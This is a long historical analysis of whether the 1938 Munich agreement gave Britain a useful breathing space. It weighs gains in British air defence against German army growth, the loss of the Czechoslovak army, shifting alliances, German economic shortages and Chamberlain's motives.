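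Distance was a greater obstacle for the Luftwaffe. Germany's main fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, could fight only about 300 km from its base, and London is more than 400 km from the nearest point in Germany. Bombers flying from Germany would therefore have had no escort of single-engined fighters. In 1940, German bombers without such an escort suffered prohibitive losses by day. The Gladiators would have been more useful in 1938 than their age suggests, because they would have faced bombers and not Messerschmitt 109s.

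German officers knew these limits. Murray reports that a staff member of the air fleet responsible for operations against Britain thought the Luftwaffe could inflict only pinpricks. In late September the fleet's commander, General Felmy, told his superiors that a war of destruction against England seemed out of the question with the means he had. In another work, *The Easy War*, Murray writes that Hitler ordered an offensive in the west a year later, partly to win bases in the Low Countries and northern France for the air and sea war against England.

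A thousand bombers could still have killed many people in a city defended by 142 barrage balloons. Germany might also have tried to seize Dutch airfields, although its army would have been busy fighting the Czechs. But a quick defeat of Britain was very unlikely, because in 1938 Germany was poorly equipped to attack even Britain's weak defences.

### Whether Munich speeded up fighter production

Britain had begun to expand its air force well before Munich. In the spring of 1938 the government abandoned the rule that rearmament must not disturb normal business and let the Air Ministry order nearly all the aircraft that industry could build. The Ministry expected 4,000 aircraft by April 1939 and 8,000 in the following year. The plan for using them, Scheme L, provided for 73 bomber and 38 fighter squadrons by the spring of 1940.

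After Munich, Sir Kingsley Wood, the air secretary, announced that fighters would have priority. Scheme M, which followed in November, raised the planned number of fighter squadrons to 50 and their front-line aircraft from 608 to 800. But it also included 85 heavy bomber squadrons and was due to be completed in 1942.

Historians disagree about what this change of priority achieved. Murray says that the Cabinet raised the number of fighters on order only by extending a two-year contract to three years, and that production of Hurricanes and Spitfires did not increase after Munich. Collier says that their output rose sharply towards the end of 1938 and exceeded the forecast by about a quarter in early 1939. He attributes this to the sense of urgency the crisis created.

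Murray and Collier are mostly talking about different things. A longer contract adds aircraft in its third year and none in its first, so Murray is right that the new orders did little for 1939. But he also says the factories were already building fighters faster than their contracts required, which fits Collier's figures. Murray's statement about production makes sense if he means that ministers did not order a faster rate, but it can't mean that output stayed flat.

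Postan's figures support this reading. He writes that the crisis did not directly affect the current aircraft programmes, because they already stretched the industry as far as was possible in peacetime. A drive to speed up production had begun in the summer of 1938. Monthly output of all types averaged slightly under 200 in the first half of 1938 and about 630 in the first half of 1939, and reached about 780 in September 1939. Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* attributes the timing to the change from biplanes to all-metal monoplanes, which held up the factories until 1938. Output rose fast once they had mastered it.

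So most of the increase was already on its way before Chamberlain went to Munich. That is a reason to doubt that the agreement sped up Britain's preparation, and Collier probably gives the crisis too much credit. The breathing-space argument is unaffected, because a delay helps a country more if its factories are about to triple their output than if their output is steady, whatever caused the increase.

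The factories would have kept working if war had begun in October 1938, perhaps with more urgency, but Fighter Command would have been losing aircraft while it tried to expand. Dye's figures for the 1940 campaign in France show how quickly it could lose them. Britain sent 452 Hurricanes, and 66 returned. In September 1938 it had only five Hurricane squadrons.

### Whether defence grew faster than attack

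Germany was expanding its air force too. By Postan's figures, its front-line strength rose 27 per cent, from 2,847 aircraft in August 1938 to 3,609 at the beginning of September 1939. Over nearly the same period, Britain went from five squadrons of modern fighters to 26. The number of German bombers rose only slightly, from 1,128 to 1,180.

Germany had 1,726 bombers by April 1940 but lost many in the campaign in the west. On 10 August, as the main air offensive began, 998 were serviceable by Dye's count, slightly fewer than at the time of Munich. The bombers were better by then, and their crews had fought in several campaigns. But the number of British squadrons with modern fighters had increased about tenfold since Munich, so Ismay was right that Britain could improve its defence faster than Germany improved its bomber force.

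Saundby made a simpler argument. He thought Britain and Germany had built aircraft at roughly equal rates between Munich and the invasion of France. If Germany started with three times as many modern aircraft as Britain, and each side then added as many as Britain had begun with, Germany's advantage would fall from 3:1 to 2:1. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends on which aircraft one counts. In August 1940 the Luftwaffe outnumbered Fighter Command by more than 3:1 in total aircraft, as Dye notes, yet Britain had 1,095 Hurricanes and Spitfires against 934 German single-engined fighters.

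Much of the British gain came after the war had started. In 1939 Germany built 1,541 single-seat fighters and Britain 1,324, but in 1940 Britain built 4,283 and Germany 1,870. The Air Staff had calculated in 1938 that the main home defence system needed 46 fighter squadrons. When war broke out, Fighter Command had 35, after setting aside four for France. It passed 46 only during the next ten months, while Germany was fighting elsewhere or not fighting much.

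In Ismay's terms, six months would have been too short. In the spring of 1939 only about two-thirds of the planned radar stations were ready, communications were incomplete, and London still lacked the trained crews and equipment to put up its balloons properly. Twelve months gave Britain a working system that was short of fighters and guns, and the defence that won in 1940 had taken nearly twenty-two months.

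Munich may have gained Britain less than those twenty-two months. A war that started in October 1938 might not have brought the bombers to London that month, because Germany would have had to fight the Czechs first. Murray notes that many defenders of Munich assume Germany would then have beaten France in the spring of 1939. In that case the main attack on Britain would have come that summer, and the fair comparison is between the summers of 1939 and 1940. Britain was still much better prepared in the second summer, having roughly doubled its modern fighter squadrons and its heavy guns over the year. Murray rejects the assumption about France, however, because he doubts that the German army of 1938 could have defeated it. If it could not, German fighters would have remained out of range of London.

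The fall of France in June 1940 also made the defenders' task much harder. German aircraft could now reach western ports that had hardly any radar, and Air Commodore Stevenson, who had been pressing for more fighters since March, calculated that Britain needed 120 squadrons to be secure. Fighter Command had 58, and it was seriously short of trained pilots because the factories could replace Hurricanes faster than the training schools could replace pilots. Britain won with about half the squadrons Stevenson wanted, which suggests that such calculations were rough, but also that a somewhat weaker Fighter Command might have lost.

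Grimwood objects that Slessor and Collier take the Battle of Britain for granted. Germany could fight it only because its army had reached the Channel. Ismay treated a stronger German army as a loss on land that better air defences would outweigh. But that army captured the airfields from which Messerschmitts could escort bombers to London, so the loss on land also increased the threat from the air.

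## The case that the year after Munich favoured Germany

Churchill (1948) argued in *The Second World War* that the year's breathing space had left Britain and France "in a much worse position compared with Hitler's Germany". He set out the figures for British and German air power but wrote that they did not change this conclusion. He thought the German army could not have defeated France in 1938 or 1939, and that Germany could not turn its whole air force on Britain until it had done so. He saw "no merit in putting off a war for a year" if the war would then be harder to win (reprinted by the International Churchill Society, 2015).

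According to the historian Peden, Churchill's account went largely unchallenged until A. J. P. Taylor published *The Origins of the Second World War* in 1961. Its main defenders since then include Murray and P. E. Caquet, a Cambridge historian whose *1938 vs. 1940* (2018) summarises his book on Munich and a longer article in the *International History Review*. They argue that the German army grew much faster than the French one. When Britain and France (the Allies) gave up Czechoslovakia, they argue, the Allies lost the support of its army and Germany gained its arsenal. They also point out that by August 1939 the Soviet Union, previously a possible enemy of Germany, had become its supplier.

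### The growth of the German army

Armies count their strength in divisions, formations of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 men. The table combines Caquet's comparison of French and German divisions with Murray's count of German armoured divisions.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 | May 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French lead over Germany, in divisions | +15 | −24 | −45 |
| German armoured divisions | 3 | 6 | 10 |

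The balance moved towards Germany by 39 divisions in the year after Munich and by another 21 in the eight months before the attack on France.

Even in 1938, there was good reason to expect Germany to add divisions faster than France. Caquet writes that France was already armed at or close to its full potential. Germany had far more people and was still expanding its army. It had reintroduced conscription only in 1935, so it had been forming new divisions for three years at the time of Munich and for almost five by May 1940.

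Britain could not make up the difference. In September 1938 it could have sent two under-equipped divisions to the Continent, and a year later its expeditionary force had five.

German equipment improved as well. The three armoured divisions of 1938 had only light tanks, which Murray calls already obsolete. One of the two models, the Panzer I, had machine guns but no cannon. According to Caquet, the heavier Panzer III and IV were still prototypes in 1938, and the first production runs reached the army in 1939. The parachute and glider troops who captured Belgium's border fortresses in 1940 were still forming at the time of Munich. Murray notes that ten armoured divisions only just broke through the French defences in the Ardennes in May 1940, and he doubts that three divisions of light tanks could have done it.

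A count of divisions leaves out tanks, aircraft and arms production. Grimwood points out that France still had more tanks than Germany in 1940. Caquet's claim that France had nearly reached its limit is truer of men than of weapons, because French arms factories were working at an impressive rate by 1940, according to a HistoryNet article. The French air force was still changing to modern aircraft. Murray says that it had two outstanding fighter models in May 1940 but that between 50 and 70 per cent of its squadrons' aircraft were out of action. Germany had had the same troubles in 1937 and 1938, and Britain in 1939. France would have had a much better air force if the attack had come a year later.

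If France had more tanks and still lost, tank numbers alone cannot explain its defeat. Adam Tooze, a historian of the Nazi economy, told Laurence Rees that the German plan was a spectacular gamble. Germany packed its attacking forces together and sent them through the Ardennes to the Channel, which exposed them to a devastating counterattack if its opponents could organise one in time. The Germans understood that they would lose the war if the plan failed. Tooze thinks the plan's success has badly distorted how people judge the odds it had beforehand.

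Germany did not have this plan until early 1940. The offensive that Hitler ordered in October 1939 was meant only to win bases and weaken the Allied armies. He adopted a plan to destroy the Allied position on the Continent only later, as Murray recounts in *The Easy War*.

The critics can argue that the interval gave Germany an army with which a gamble like the 1940 attack on France might succeed, though not that the extra divisions made the fall of France inevitable. The evidence about tanks seems to support this. The same caution applies to the assumption that Germany would have beaten France in the spring of 1939, when its army had only begun to acquire the means for the victory of 1940.

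### The loss of the Czechoslovak army

Grimwood quotes Collier's line that the Allies bought their respite "at the cost of some thirty Czech divisions", but puts the number at 35. A 2013 HistoryNet article counts 19 active and 11 reserve Czech divisions, against 37 active German ones. Dilawar writes in *Before It's Too Late*, an interview with Caquet, that Czechoslovakia ordered mobilisation on 23 September and had more than a million men under arms within five days. The army was well equipped, and most of the country's border with Germany ran through mountains.

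With 30 Czech divisions added to France's lead of 15, the Allies were 45 divisions ahead of Germany in September 1938, but by May 1940 they were 45 behind. These totals are crude because they treat all divisions as equal and leave out Britain, Poland, Belgium and the Netherlands, but they give an idea of the scale of the change.

Historians disagree about how well Czechoslovakia could have held out. Chamberlain told his sister in March 1938 that one had only to look at the map to see that neither France nor Britain could save it. Germany's annexation of Austria that month had put German troops on Czechoslovakia's southern border too, and almost a quarter of the country's people were German. Murray concedes that the Czech position seemed strategically hopeless, though the country was far easier to defend than Poland. Caquet is more hopeful because he thinks France and Czechoslovakia together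 outnumbered the German army by two to one.

The critics' argument does not depend on a Czech victory. Murray says Germany had barely enough divisions for a campaign against Czechoslovakia and only a handful left to guard the French frontier. Even in a short campaign, Germany would have lost men and aircraft and used up fuel, and the fighting would have used up or destroyed many of the Czech weapons that Germany later captured intact.

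It is much less certain that France would have taken advantage of this. The Siegfried Line, Germany's fortifications facing France, barely existed in 1938, and the HistoryNet article on Czechoslovakia predicts that a full-scale British and French assault on it would have promptly defeated Germany. But France planned for "total war or nothing", as Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* puts it. Its army depended on calling up all its reservists, so it had little ability to make a quick, limited attack. Murray himself expects that France would have made few incursions. In September 1939, when most of the German army was in Poland, France made only a brief advance into the Saar and then withdrew.

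The claim that the Allies would have won quickly in 1938 is therefore weak. HistoryNet's fallback argument is that even a limited Allied response would have led to a war of attrition that Germany would eventually have lost. In that case, France would only have had to avoid defeat.

### What Germany took in March 1939

When German troops occupied Prague, they captured the equipment of the Czechoslovak army, which had not fought. HistoryNet lists 1,502 aircraft, 469 tanks, 500 anti-aircraft guns, 43,000 machine guns, a million rifles and three million artillery rounds. Germany also acquired the Škoda Works, one of Europe's great arms manufacturers, and dismantled Czech fortifications to reuse them in the Siegfried Line.

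Historians give very different figures for how much of the German army these weapons equipped. Some of them are counting what Germany seized and others what it used:

- HistoryNet says that the stock was enough in theory for 30 divisions, while Grimwood says 15 infantry divisions.
- In a book of 1984 that HistoryNet quotes, Murray estimated that about ten German divisions received some or all of their arms from it.
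- In his later article Murray mentions four infantry divisions and all the Waffen SS divisions that invaded France.

Germany sold much of the rest to Romania and other Balkan countries for badly needed foreign currency. The best estimate of the German army's direct gain is therefore about ten divisions.

The figures for tanks are easier to reconcile. Murray says that three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France had Czech tanks, including Erwin Rommel's division, and Grimwood also gives three. Caquet says that Czechoslovakia built a third of the tanks that broke through the French front. He may be basing this on the same three divisions, but they would account for a third of the tanks only if they had at least as many tanks as the other divisions and all of them were Czech. Caquet also writes that the tanks that broke through were Panzer IIIs and IVs, which were German, so his two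 statements cannot both be exact. Murray's count of divisions is safer. The figure of 469 covers only the tanks Germany captured in March 1939, and Czech factories went on building more afterwards.

Germany added seven armoured divisions between Munich and the invasion of France, and equipped three of them with Czech tanks. Armoured divisions were the part of the German army that mattered most in May 1940.

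The currency mattered less than some accounts suggest. Germany obtained $28.3 million in gold, or about 70 million marks at the official exchange rate. Its imports cost 472 million marks in January 1939, so the gold would have covered less than five days' imports. In practice the gold went further, because Germany conducted about half its trade through barter and other bilateral deals and needed hard currency only for the rest. The raw materials and factories were probably worth more.

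The March transfers belong among the harms of delay, even though Chamberlain gave up only the Sudetenland and Hitler broke the agreement when he took the rest. The agreement removed the main obstacle to those transfers by giving Germany the Czech fortifications, which were in the Sudetenland. Without the fortifications, the Czech president, Emil Hácha, had no good way to resist when Hitler threatened to have hundreds of bombers attack Prague within hours.

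Caquet's count also lets us roughly separate the effect of giving up Czechoslovakia from that of Germany's faster growth. If the Allies had gained the same twenty months without giving up Czechoslovakia, they would have kept thirty Czech divisions, and Germany would have had to find arms elsewhere for about ten of its own. If it could not, its lead of 45 divisions in May 1940 would have been about five. By this estimate, the concession accounts for some 40 of the 90 divisions by which the balance moved. The difference in preparation rates accounts for the other 50, so the Allies would have lost ground on land even without the concession.

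### The change of alliances

Before Munich, Czechoslovakia had treaties with both France and the Soviet Union. Caquet argues that Germany was entirely isolated at the time, because the Soviet Union had made it very clear that it would fight, Romania and Yugoslavia would have restrained Hungary, and Poland was a likely ally against Germany. A year later, Britain and France had only Poland as an ally in the east. Poland was still mobilising when Germany attacked, and the Soviet Union then invaded it from the east.

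People noticed the change at the time. *Immense Change*, a newspaper article published in New Zealand in December 1938, said that France's whole system of alliances in eastern Europe had collapsed, and that until then France and Britain had felt stronger than Germany.

Caquet is too confident about Soviet help. The Soviet Union's treaty with Czechoslovakia required it to act only if France helped first, as Telford Taylor explains in *Munich*, and it was unclear whether the duty would apply at once or only after proceedings at the League of Nations. Soviet troops would also have had to cross Poland or Romania to reach the Czechs. Hans von Herwarth, a German diplomat, drove from Moscow to Odessa in late July 1938 and found no sign that Soviet forces were preparing to move. That was two months before the crisis peaked, so it doesn't prove that the Soviets would have stayed out, but it is a reason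 for caution.

Poland was no more dependable. Murray describes the Poles as undecided, hoping to attack Germany if Britain and France fought and to take some of Czechoslovakia if they did not. Britain and France did not fight, and Poland took some Czechoslovak territory.

The critics' argument is stronger if it does not rely on Soviet help. If the Soviet Union had merely stayed out of a war in 1938, Germany would have faced a British blockade with few other sources of supply. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, and Soviet deliveries to Germany then accelerated. A few days after the signing, Hitler told Mussolini that the pact would free all his forces in the east once Poland was beaten. The year's delay left the Allies facing a Soviet Union that was helping Germany, when in 1938 it might have been neutral.

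It is harder to say whether Munich caused this. According to Bennett's *What's the context?*, Stalin believed that the Western powers wanted Hitler to attack Russia, and Munich seemed to him to prove it. Bennett calls these beliefs delusions, but Stalin acted on them. But the pact came almost eleven months after Munich, and Murray criticises Britain's slow and hesitant approach to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939. A better effort that summer might have prevented the pact, so it would be wrong to blame the pact entirely on Munich.

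The Allies gained politically from the delay. The occupation of Prague outraged the British public, and the government made a serious commitment to the Continent for the first time. Murray thinks public anger then forced Chamberlain and Daladier to declare war over Poland. In 1938 they would have gone to war with less support at home. But by May 1940 this greater resolve had not made up for the loss of thirty divisions.

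### Germany's shortages

Coal was the only important raw material Germany had in abundance. The country imported much of its oil, rubber and metal ore, and had little foreign currency to pay for them. In *The Luftwaffe* (1983), Murray reports that in June 1938 fuel stocks could meet only 25 per cent of mobilisation needs, or on average about four months of full wartime needs. Stocks of aviation lubricants could meet as little as 6 per cent of mobilisation needs.

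The Munich crisis made the shortages worse, because Germany was mobilising against the Czechs while building the Siegfried Line. By October many arms manufacturers were using up their emergency stocks. Romania indicated at the end of September that it was about to stop exporting oil to Germany. The Reich Defence Committee, which coordinated preparations for war, reported that a catastrophe would have been inevitable if the tension had lasted beyond 10 October.

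War with Britain would also have brought a naval blockade. Germany depended on Swedish iron ore, much of it shipped along the Norwegian coast, and its navy was probably too weak to secure that route. Murray argues that the German economy could not have supported a major war, though he does not think it would have collapsed.

These troubles continued after Munich. In November Hermann Göring, who ran both the air force and the rearmament economy, admitted that factories were at full capacity, no more workers were available and Germany had no foreign currency left. The regime told the armed forces that export orders would take priority over military ones. On 30 January 1939 Hitler announced an "export battle" to earn foreign currency, and the government cut the armed forces' allocations of steel by 30 per cent, copper by 20 per cent, aluminium by 47 per cent and cement by at least a quarter.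 Murray gives the cut in rubber as 14 per cent in two of his works and 30 per cent in the third.

Murray uses the cuts to support the critics' case, but they also complicate it. They show both how weak Germany was in 1938 and that it was struggling to keep up the pace of its preparations a few months later. If Germany was exhausting itself, the delay might have helped the Allies. Yet the cuts did not stop German rearmament. Aircraft production rose from 5,235 in 1938 to 8,295 in 1939, and the army continued to form divisions.

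Czechoslovakia is part of the explanation. Murray argues that Germany's shortages made seizing the rest of the country overwhelmingly tempting, because it had industry, foreign exchange and stocks of raw materials. HistoryNet considers a scenario in which Britain and France stood firm at Munich and Hitler put off his invasion to rearm. It concludes that Germany would then have lacked the resources to reach the strength it had in 1939 and 1940. That conclusion may be too strong, since Germany also had Austria's resources and could have cut civilian consumption further. But the concession at Munich clearly eased the pressure on Germany when its preparations were in difficulty.

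### Why Hitler did not wait longer

Tooze argues that Hitler went to war in 1939 because he expected Germany's position to get worse. British rearmament had become intense at the beginning of the year, just as Germany had to cut back. Hitler had also convinced himself that a world Jewish conspiracy controlled the United States, so he expected American industry to eventually support Britain and France. The Germans knew their situation was bad in the autumn of 1939 and predicted, correctly in Tooze's view, that it would be worse between 1940 and 1942.

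This is the motive for an early attack that Fearon's theory describes. Hitler mentioned it himself. On 22 August 1939 he told his senior commanders that Germany's economy could "only hold out for a few more years". He was trying to persuade them to accept a war, so the speech is not perfect evidence of what he believed, and he gave more prominence to the danger that somebody might kill him. But the economic difficulty was real. Blusiewicz, in *Flucht nach vorn*, sets out three courses open to the regime that August:

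1. It could fight a limited war against Poland and use the plunder to keep rearming.
2. It could adopt severe austerity and move resources from heavy industry back to consumer goods and exports.
3. It could continue as before and run into an inflationary and financial crisis.

A government that regarded war as essential to the nation was never likely to choose austerity.

The theory also raised the question of why Hitler did not attack sooner. He seems to have wanted to. Both Murray and Tooze say he soon regretted not fighting in 1938. Murray thinks Hitler negotiated partly because the Luftwaffe was not ready. So he accepted a delay while his preparations were unfinished, then saw the trend turning against him in 1939.

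A longer interval might well have helped the Allies. Britain's production of tanks, excluding light tanks, rose from 29 in the last quarter of 1938 to 280 in the second quarter of 1940, according to figures Grimwood reproduces from Postan's official history. In March 1939 the government decided to equip an army of 32 divisions, but a War Office official warned that the new factories would produce nothing for a year. Much of what Britain began in the spring of 1939 therefore could not reach its army before the summer of 1940, when France fell.

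The break-even calculation assumes that both sides arm at a steady rate, and the Allies' rate was rising while Germany's was under strain. But Hitler would choose when the war began, so the Allies could not count on anything that would be ready only in 1941, no matter how much they had ordered.

Hitler did not fully control the timing of the war. By the summer of 1939 he seems to have believed that Britain would stay out of a war over Poland, and the British and French declarations of war gave him a bigger war than he had planned. He wanted to attack in the west that autumn. Germany's import tonnage had fallen by 57 per cent, and he warned in October that time favoured its enemies. His generals objected that the army was not ready, and one of the worst winters in memory forced him to postpone the attack repeatedly.

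Those extra months helped Hitler. The army used them to bring its reserve divisions up to standard, and the Luftwaffe grew from 4,161 aircraft to 5,178. He was right that the blockade was hurting Germany, since its petroleum reserves fell by a third between September and May, but wrong that the winter favoured the Allies on land. Britain and France could have ended this delay by attacking, but they also chose to wait.

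### Who gained, by contest and by date

The table compares a war starting on each date with one starting in October 1938. The last column is a guess about a war that never happened.

| Contest | War in September 1939 | Attack in the west in May 1940 | War put off until 1941 or 1942 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air defence of Britain | Britain gained | Britain gained more | Britain would probably have gained more again |
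| Land war in France | Germany gained | Germany gained more | Uncertain, with Allied arms production rising |
| Long economic war | Germany probably gained | Germany probably gained | The Allies would probably have gained |

In the air, Britain gave up little at Munich that directly protected it from bombers, and its defences then improved faster than Germany's ability to attack them. Within about a year, the delay had helped Britain's air defence more than Munich had hurt it. On land, the Allies lost about thirty Czechoslovak divisions at the start, and their armies then grew more slowly than Germany's. Their disadvantage therefore increased each month, and no delay ending by May 1940 could have made up for the initial loss.

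The economic contest is the hardest to judge. Germany was close to exhaustion in October 1938. By the autumn of 1939 it had Czech stocks and factories and an agreement with the Soviet Union, so a blockade threatened it less than one would have a year earlier. But Britain had begun to rearm in earnest, and the Allies could draw on their empires and buy from the United States. Those advantages take years to decide a war, but they would probably have outweighed Germany's gains if France had held out.

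The land war matters most because it decided whether the Luftwaffe could use airfields near the Channel and whether the blockade would have time to work. By that measure, the delay from Munich to May 1940 favoured Germany, and Churchill, Murray and Caquet are right about the overall result. The balance was already worse for the Allies in September 1939, but by Churchill's account Germany still could not have beaten France then, and the Allies' position deteriorated most over the following eight months.

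The critics are less convincing about the war that would have happened instead. Caquet thinks Germany would have faced defeat in 1938, possibly quickly, but that depends on French attacks that Murray does not expect and Soviet help that nobody can be sure of. The International Churchill Society adds that senior Germans had a credible plan to depose Hitler if Britain and France stood firm, but the plan was never tried, so it deserves little weight. A long war of attrition was more likely. France might have fought it badly, but Germany would have had to break the French front with three divisions of light tanks and about four months' fuel.

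## What Britain meant to do with the time and what it knew of Germany's pace

Britain's stronger air defences were the result of a strategy if Chamberlain accepted the Munich terms in order to rearm, but owed much to luck if he expected peace. His intentions also affected how fast Britain prepared, because a government orders more weapons, and different ones, when it expects war than when it hopes to avoid it. But even a firm plan to rearm justified delay only if ministers had some idea of how fast Germany was preparing.

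### Four explanations of Chamberlain's policy

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany mainly to gain time. They reject the traditional view that Britain naively tried to keep the peace by satisfying Hitler's grievances. They define appeasement as a policy of sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government may use it to settle a rival's grievances for good, to calm a lesser threat while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected a war eventually. These leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted to Germany by 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

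Ministers talked about needing time. In March 1938 Chamberlain told colleagues that Britain was "in no position from the armament point of view" to go to war over Czechoslovakia. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, said that the factories were only then nearing the stage where spending on rearmament would produce results. Pischedda notes that Chamberlain also stressed the need for military strength in private letters to his sisters, so he was probably not just trying to quieten his critics. But these are all reasons not to fight in 1938, and someone who hoped to avoid war altogether could also have given them.

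Barros, Imlay and colleagues soon debated the thesis in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009). Other accounts of Chamberlain's policy differ from the thesis mainly over what Britain meant to use the time for.

Christopher Layne, whose 2008 article Pischedda summarises, agrees that Chamberlain was gaining time but thinks the aim was deterrence. Because Britain was short of money and allies, Chamberlain wanted enough bombers to do Germany unacceptable damage and enough air defence to rule out a quick German victory. Germany would then face a long war against an empire with a superior navy, and would prefer to negotiate. In Layne's words, Britain had to become "strong enough to avoid war, not to fight one". Chamberlain similarly said in 1939 that adequate defences would stop the other side from winning "except at such a cost as to make it not worth while".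 Such a deterrent, like the air defence Ismay wanted, only had to reach a threshold.

In *When states appease*, Trubowitz and Harris (2014) argue that leaders are most likely to appease when the need for security conflicts sharply with what they want to do at home. Chamberlain's party depended on working-class votes and could lose power through a small change in its support. In 1922 the Conservatives won 344 seats with 38.5 per cent of the vote, and a year later they won 258 with 38 per cent. The Cabinet had agreed in March 1936 that rearmament must not restrict social services. Ministers also feared that paying for weapons through taxes would bring back the depression, and officials worried that arms contracts would draw firms away from exports. Trubowitz and Harris imply that concessions let Chamberlain manage with fewer weapons, whereas according to Ripsman and Levy he made them so that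 Britain could build more.

Grimwood believes Chamberlain wanted to prevent a second world war rather than postpone it. Chamberlain had hated war since at least December 1917, when a young cousin died in France. On 19 March 1939, four days after German troops occupied Prague, he wrote, "I never accept the view that war is inevitable." An article from History News Network adds that he put his hopes for peace in the declaration he had persuaded Hitler to sign, more than in the settlement over Czechoslovakia. He saw the declaration as the start of lasting trust.

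Yet Chamberlain had few illusions about Hitler's character. Weeks before Munich he wrote to his sister that Britain should not let the decision between peace and war pass to "the ruler of another country and a lunatic at that". He could think Hitler dangerous and still think war avoidable, so his opinion of Hitler does not show whether he wanted time to prepare for war or hoped to prevent it. His government's spending is better evidence, because the two aims called for different purchases.

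| Explanation | Purpose of the delay | What one would expect ministers to buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaining time for a war (Ripsman and Levy) | To be ready for a war they expected | Everything the war would require, probably including an army for France, as early as possible |
| Deterrence (Layne) | To make war too costly for Germany | Bombers, fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but no large army |
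| Domestic priorities (Trubowitz and Harris) | To protect the economy and the party's programme | As little as seemed safe |
| Prevention (Grimwood) | To make peace last | Some insurance against bombing |

### What ministers bought after Munich

Early in October 1938 the Cabinet asked the armed forces what they lacked. *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940* gives the replies. The army had 44 of the 352 modern 3.7-inch anti-aircraft guns in the current programme, and 50 of the 992 two-pounder barrels it needed for use against low-flying aircraft. Only 16 of the air force's 63 satellite aerodromes were available. The Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, did not have enough clothes for the few units it could muster. The War Office expected to have only half of the planned anti-aircraft guns by April 1939.

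These figures measured shortages against existing programmes, which were too small for a war with Germany. The army's programme, for example, dated from a 1937 decision to equip it for colonial warfare. Even if Britain had filled every shortage, it would still have lacked an army that could fight in France.

Ministers sped up some preparations. Grimwood finds that Chamberlain saw the need for more fighters, more anti-aircraft guns and better civil defence. This contradicts the writer Tim Bouverie, who told History Hit (2019) that Chamberlain refused to accelerate rearmament because he had "brought back peace". Bouverie is closer to the truth about the rest of the programme. After Munich, some people in high office even began to consider disarmament again. Sir John Simon, the chancellor of the exchequer, was interested in the idea, and it remained in official papers until the end of the year.

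Chamberlain opposed three larger measures: a large army for the Continent, conscription, and a Ministry of Supply to settle competing claims on factories and raw materials. He feared conscription would end the trade unions' cooperation with rearmament, and he thought the ministry would alienate industrialists and harm the economic recovery.

Within months, Chamberlain gave way on army equipment, conscription and a Ministry of Supply. During the winter, ministers began to fear that Germany would invade the Netherlands and seize its airfields and the Channel ports. That fear, French pressure and Halifax's support enabled Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, to get more equipment for the army. Conscription followed in the spring of 1939, after Hitler had taken Prague. Opposition to a Ministry of Supply finally collapsed when ministers learned that machine tools were taking 50 to 60 weeks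 to arrive.

With those delivery times, a machine tool ordered on the day Chamberlain came home from Munich would not have arrived before Britain declared war about 48 weeks later. One ordered after the occupation of Prague would have arrived between the beginning of March and the middle of May 1940, and only then could it have begun production. A government that had given up the Sudetenland to gain a year for rearmament should have begun with whatever took longest, but Chamberlain's government left much of that work until about half the interval had gone.

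Air spending is harder to interpret. The extra fighters are consistent with every explanation. The heavy bombers planned in November 1938 were meant for 1942, so they were no use for a war in 1939 or 1940, but they make sense as a deterrent or as preparation for a very long war. The Admiralty wanted a fleet that could face two great powers at once, but it urgently lacked small ships. It estimated that it needed at least 1,110 trawlers and 300 escort vessels and minesweepers, and its programme provided for only about two-thirds of them. The historian Peden's judgement that Britain was not preparing for war "at any specific date" fits both the air and the naval plans.

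Layne's explanation best matches the purchases of October 1938 to February 1939, and Grimwood's fits Chamberlain's letters. The two are compatible, since deterrence is a way to prevent war. Domestic priorities help explain why Chamberlain fought so hard against conscription and the Ministry of Supply. Ripsman and Levy's thesis describes British policy well only after Germany occupied Prague, when preparing for war became the sole purpose of rearmament.

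The breathing-space argument does fit some officials before Munich. The chiefs of staff, the service ministries and the Committee of Imperial Defence had become increasingly convinced that war was inevitable, while most of the government kept hoping for peace until the winter. Ismay, the committee's secretary, told the Cabinet that time favoured Britain. Officials were therefore making this argument to Chamberlain at the time, before his later defenders did, though he had other reasons for wanting a settlement.

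He was not solely responsible for the neglect of the army. In *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, Gibbs concludes that the chiefs of staff substantially supported appeasement and that their views on strategy were very similar to ministers' views. British strategy until the last few months before the war was to stay out of continental Europe.

### What British intelligence believed about Germany

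British estimates of German strength changed completely between 1935 and 1937. *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010), the standard account, argues that faulty intelligence was crucial in shaping appeasement. Pischedda draws on this research for the details. From 1933 to 1935, air intelligence expected German expansion to peak in 1937 and Britain to catch up by 1939. A report in September 1936 ended that hope. "The Germans are going to have the biggest air force that they can," a Foreign Office official wrote. The Royal Air Force then effectively stopped aiming for parity. A proposal in October 1937 would have given it, by the summer of 1941, about the strength Germany was expected to have in late 1938.

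By 1938 the Air Staff was overestimating the German air force, though not wildly.

| | British estimate | Actual figure | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-line aircraft, August 1938 | 3,200 | 2,847 | 12% |
| First-line aircraft, a year later | 4,030 | 3,609 | 12% |
| Military aircraft built per month, autumn 1938 | 600 | 436 | 38% |
| Military aircraft built per month, August 1939 | 800 | 691 | 16% |

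Part of the difference comes from definitions, since no one could say exactly which German aircraft were first-line and which were reserves. Critics in Parliament were much less accurate. In the May 1938 debates, Sir Hugh Seely and Lord Lothian appeared to assume that Germany might have 8,000 first-line aircraft within a year, more than twice the real number.

The Air Staff estimated the German air force's growth better than its size. It expected Germany to add 830 first-line aircraft in a year, and Germany added 762. Growth is what matters for judging a delay, and by that standard the first-line estimates were good. But they exaggerated the force Germany had in 1938, which made an immediate war look more terrible. Ministers overestimated the size of that force, and they overestimated its ability to deliver a knock-out blow by even more.

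On land the British made the opposite mistake and underestimated the German army's growth. In February 1937 the War Office and the Industrial Intelligence Centre, which studied foreign arms industries, predicted that it would grow by 15 divisions a year. It added 32 between the spring of 1938 and the summer of 1939. Even the low estimate should have worried a government considering delay, because French numbers were not expected to change much and Britain planned to send only two divisions.

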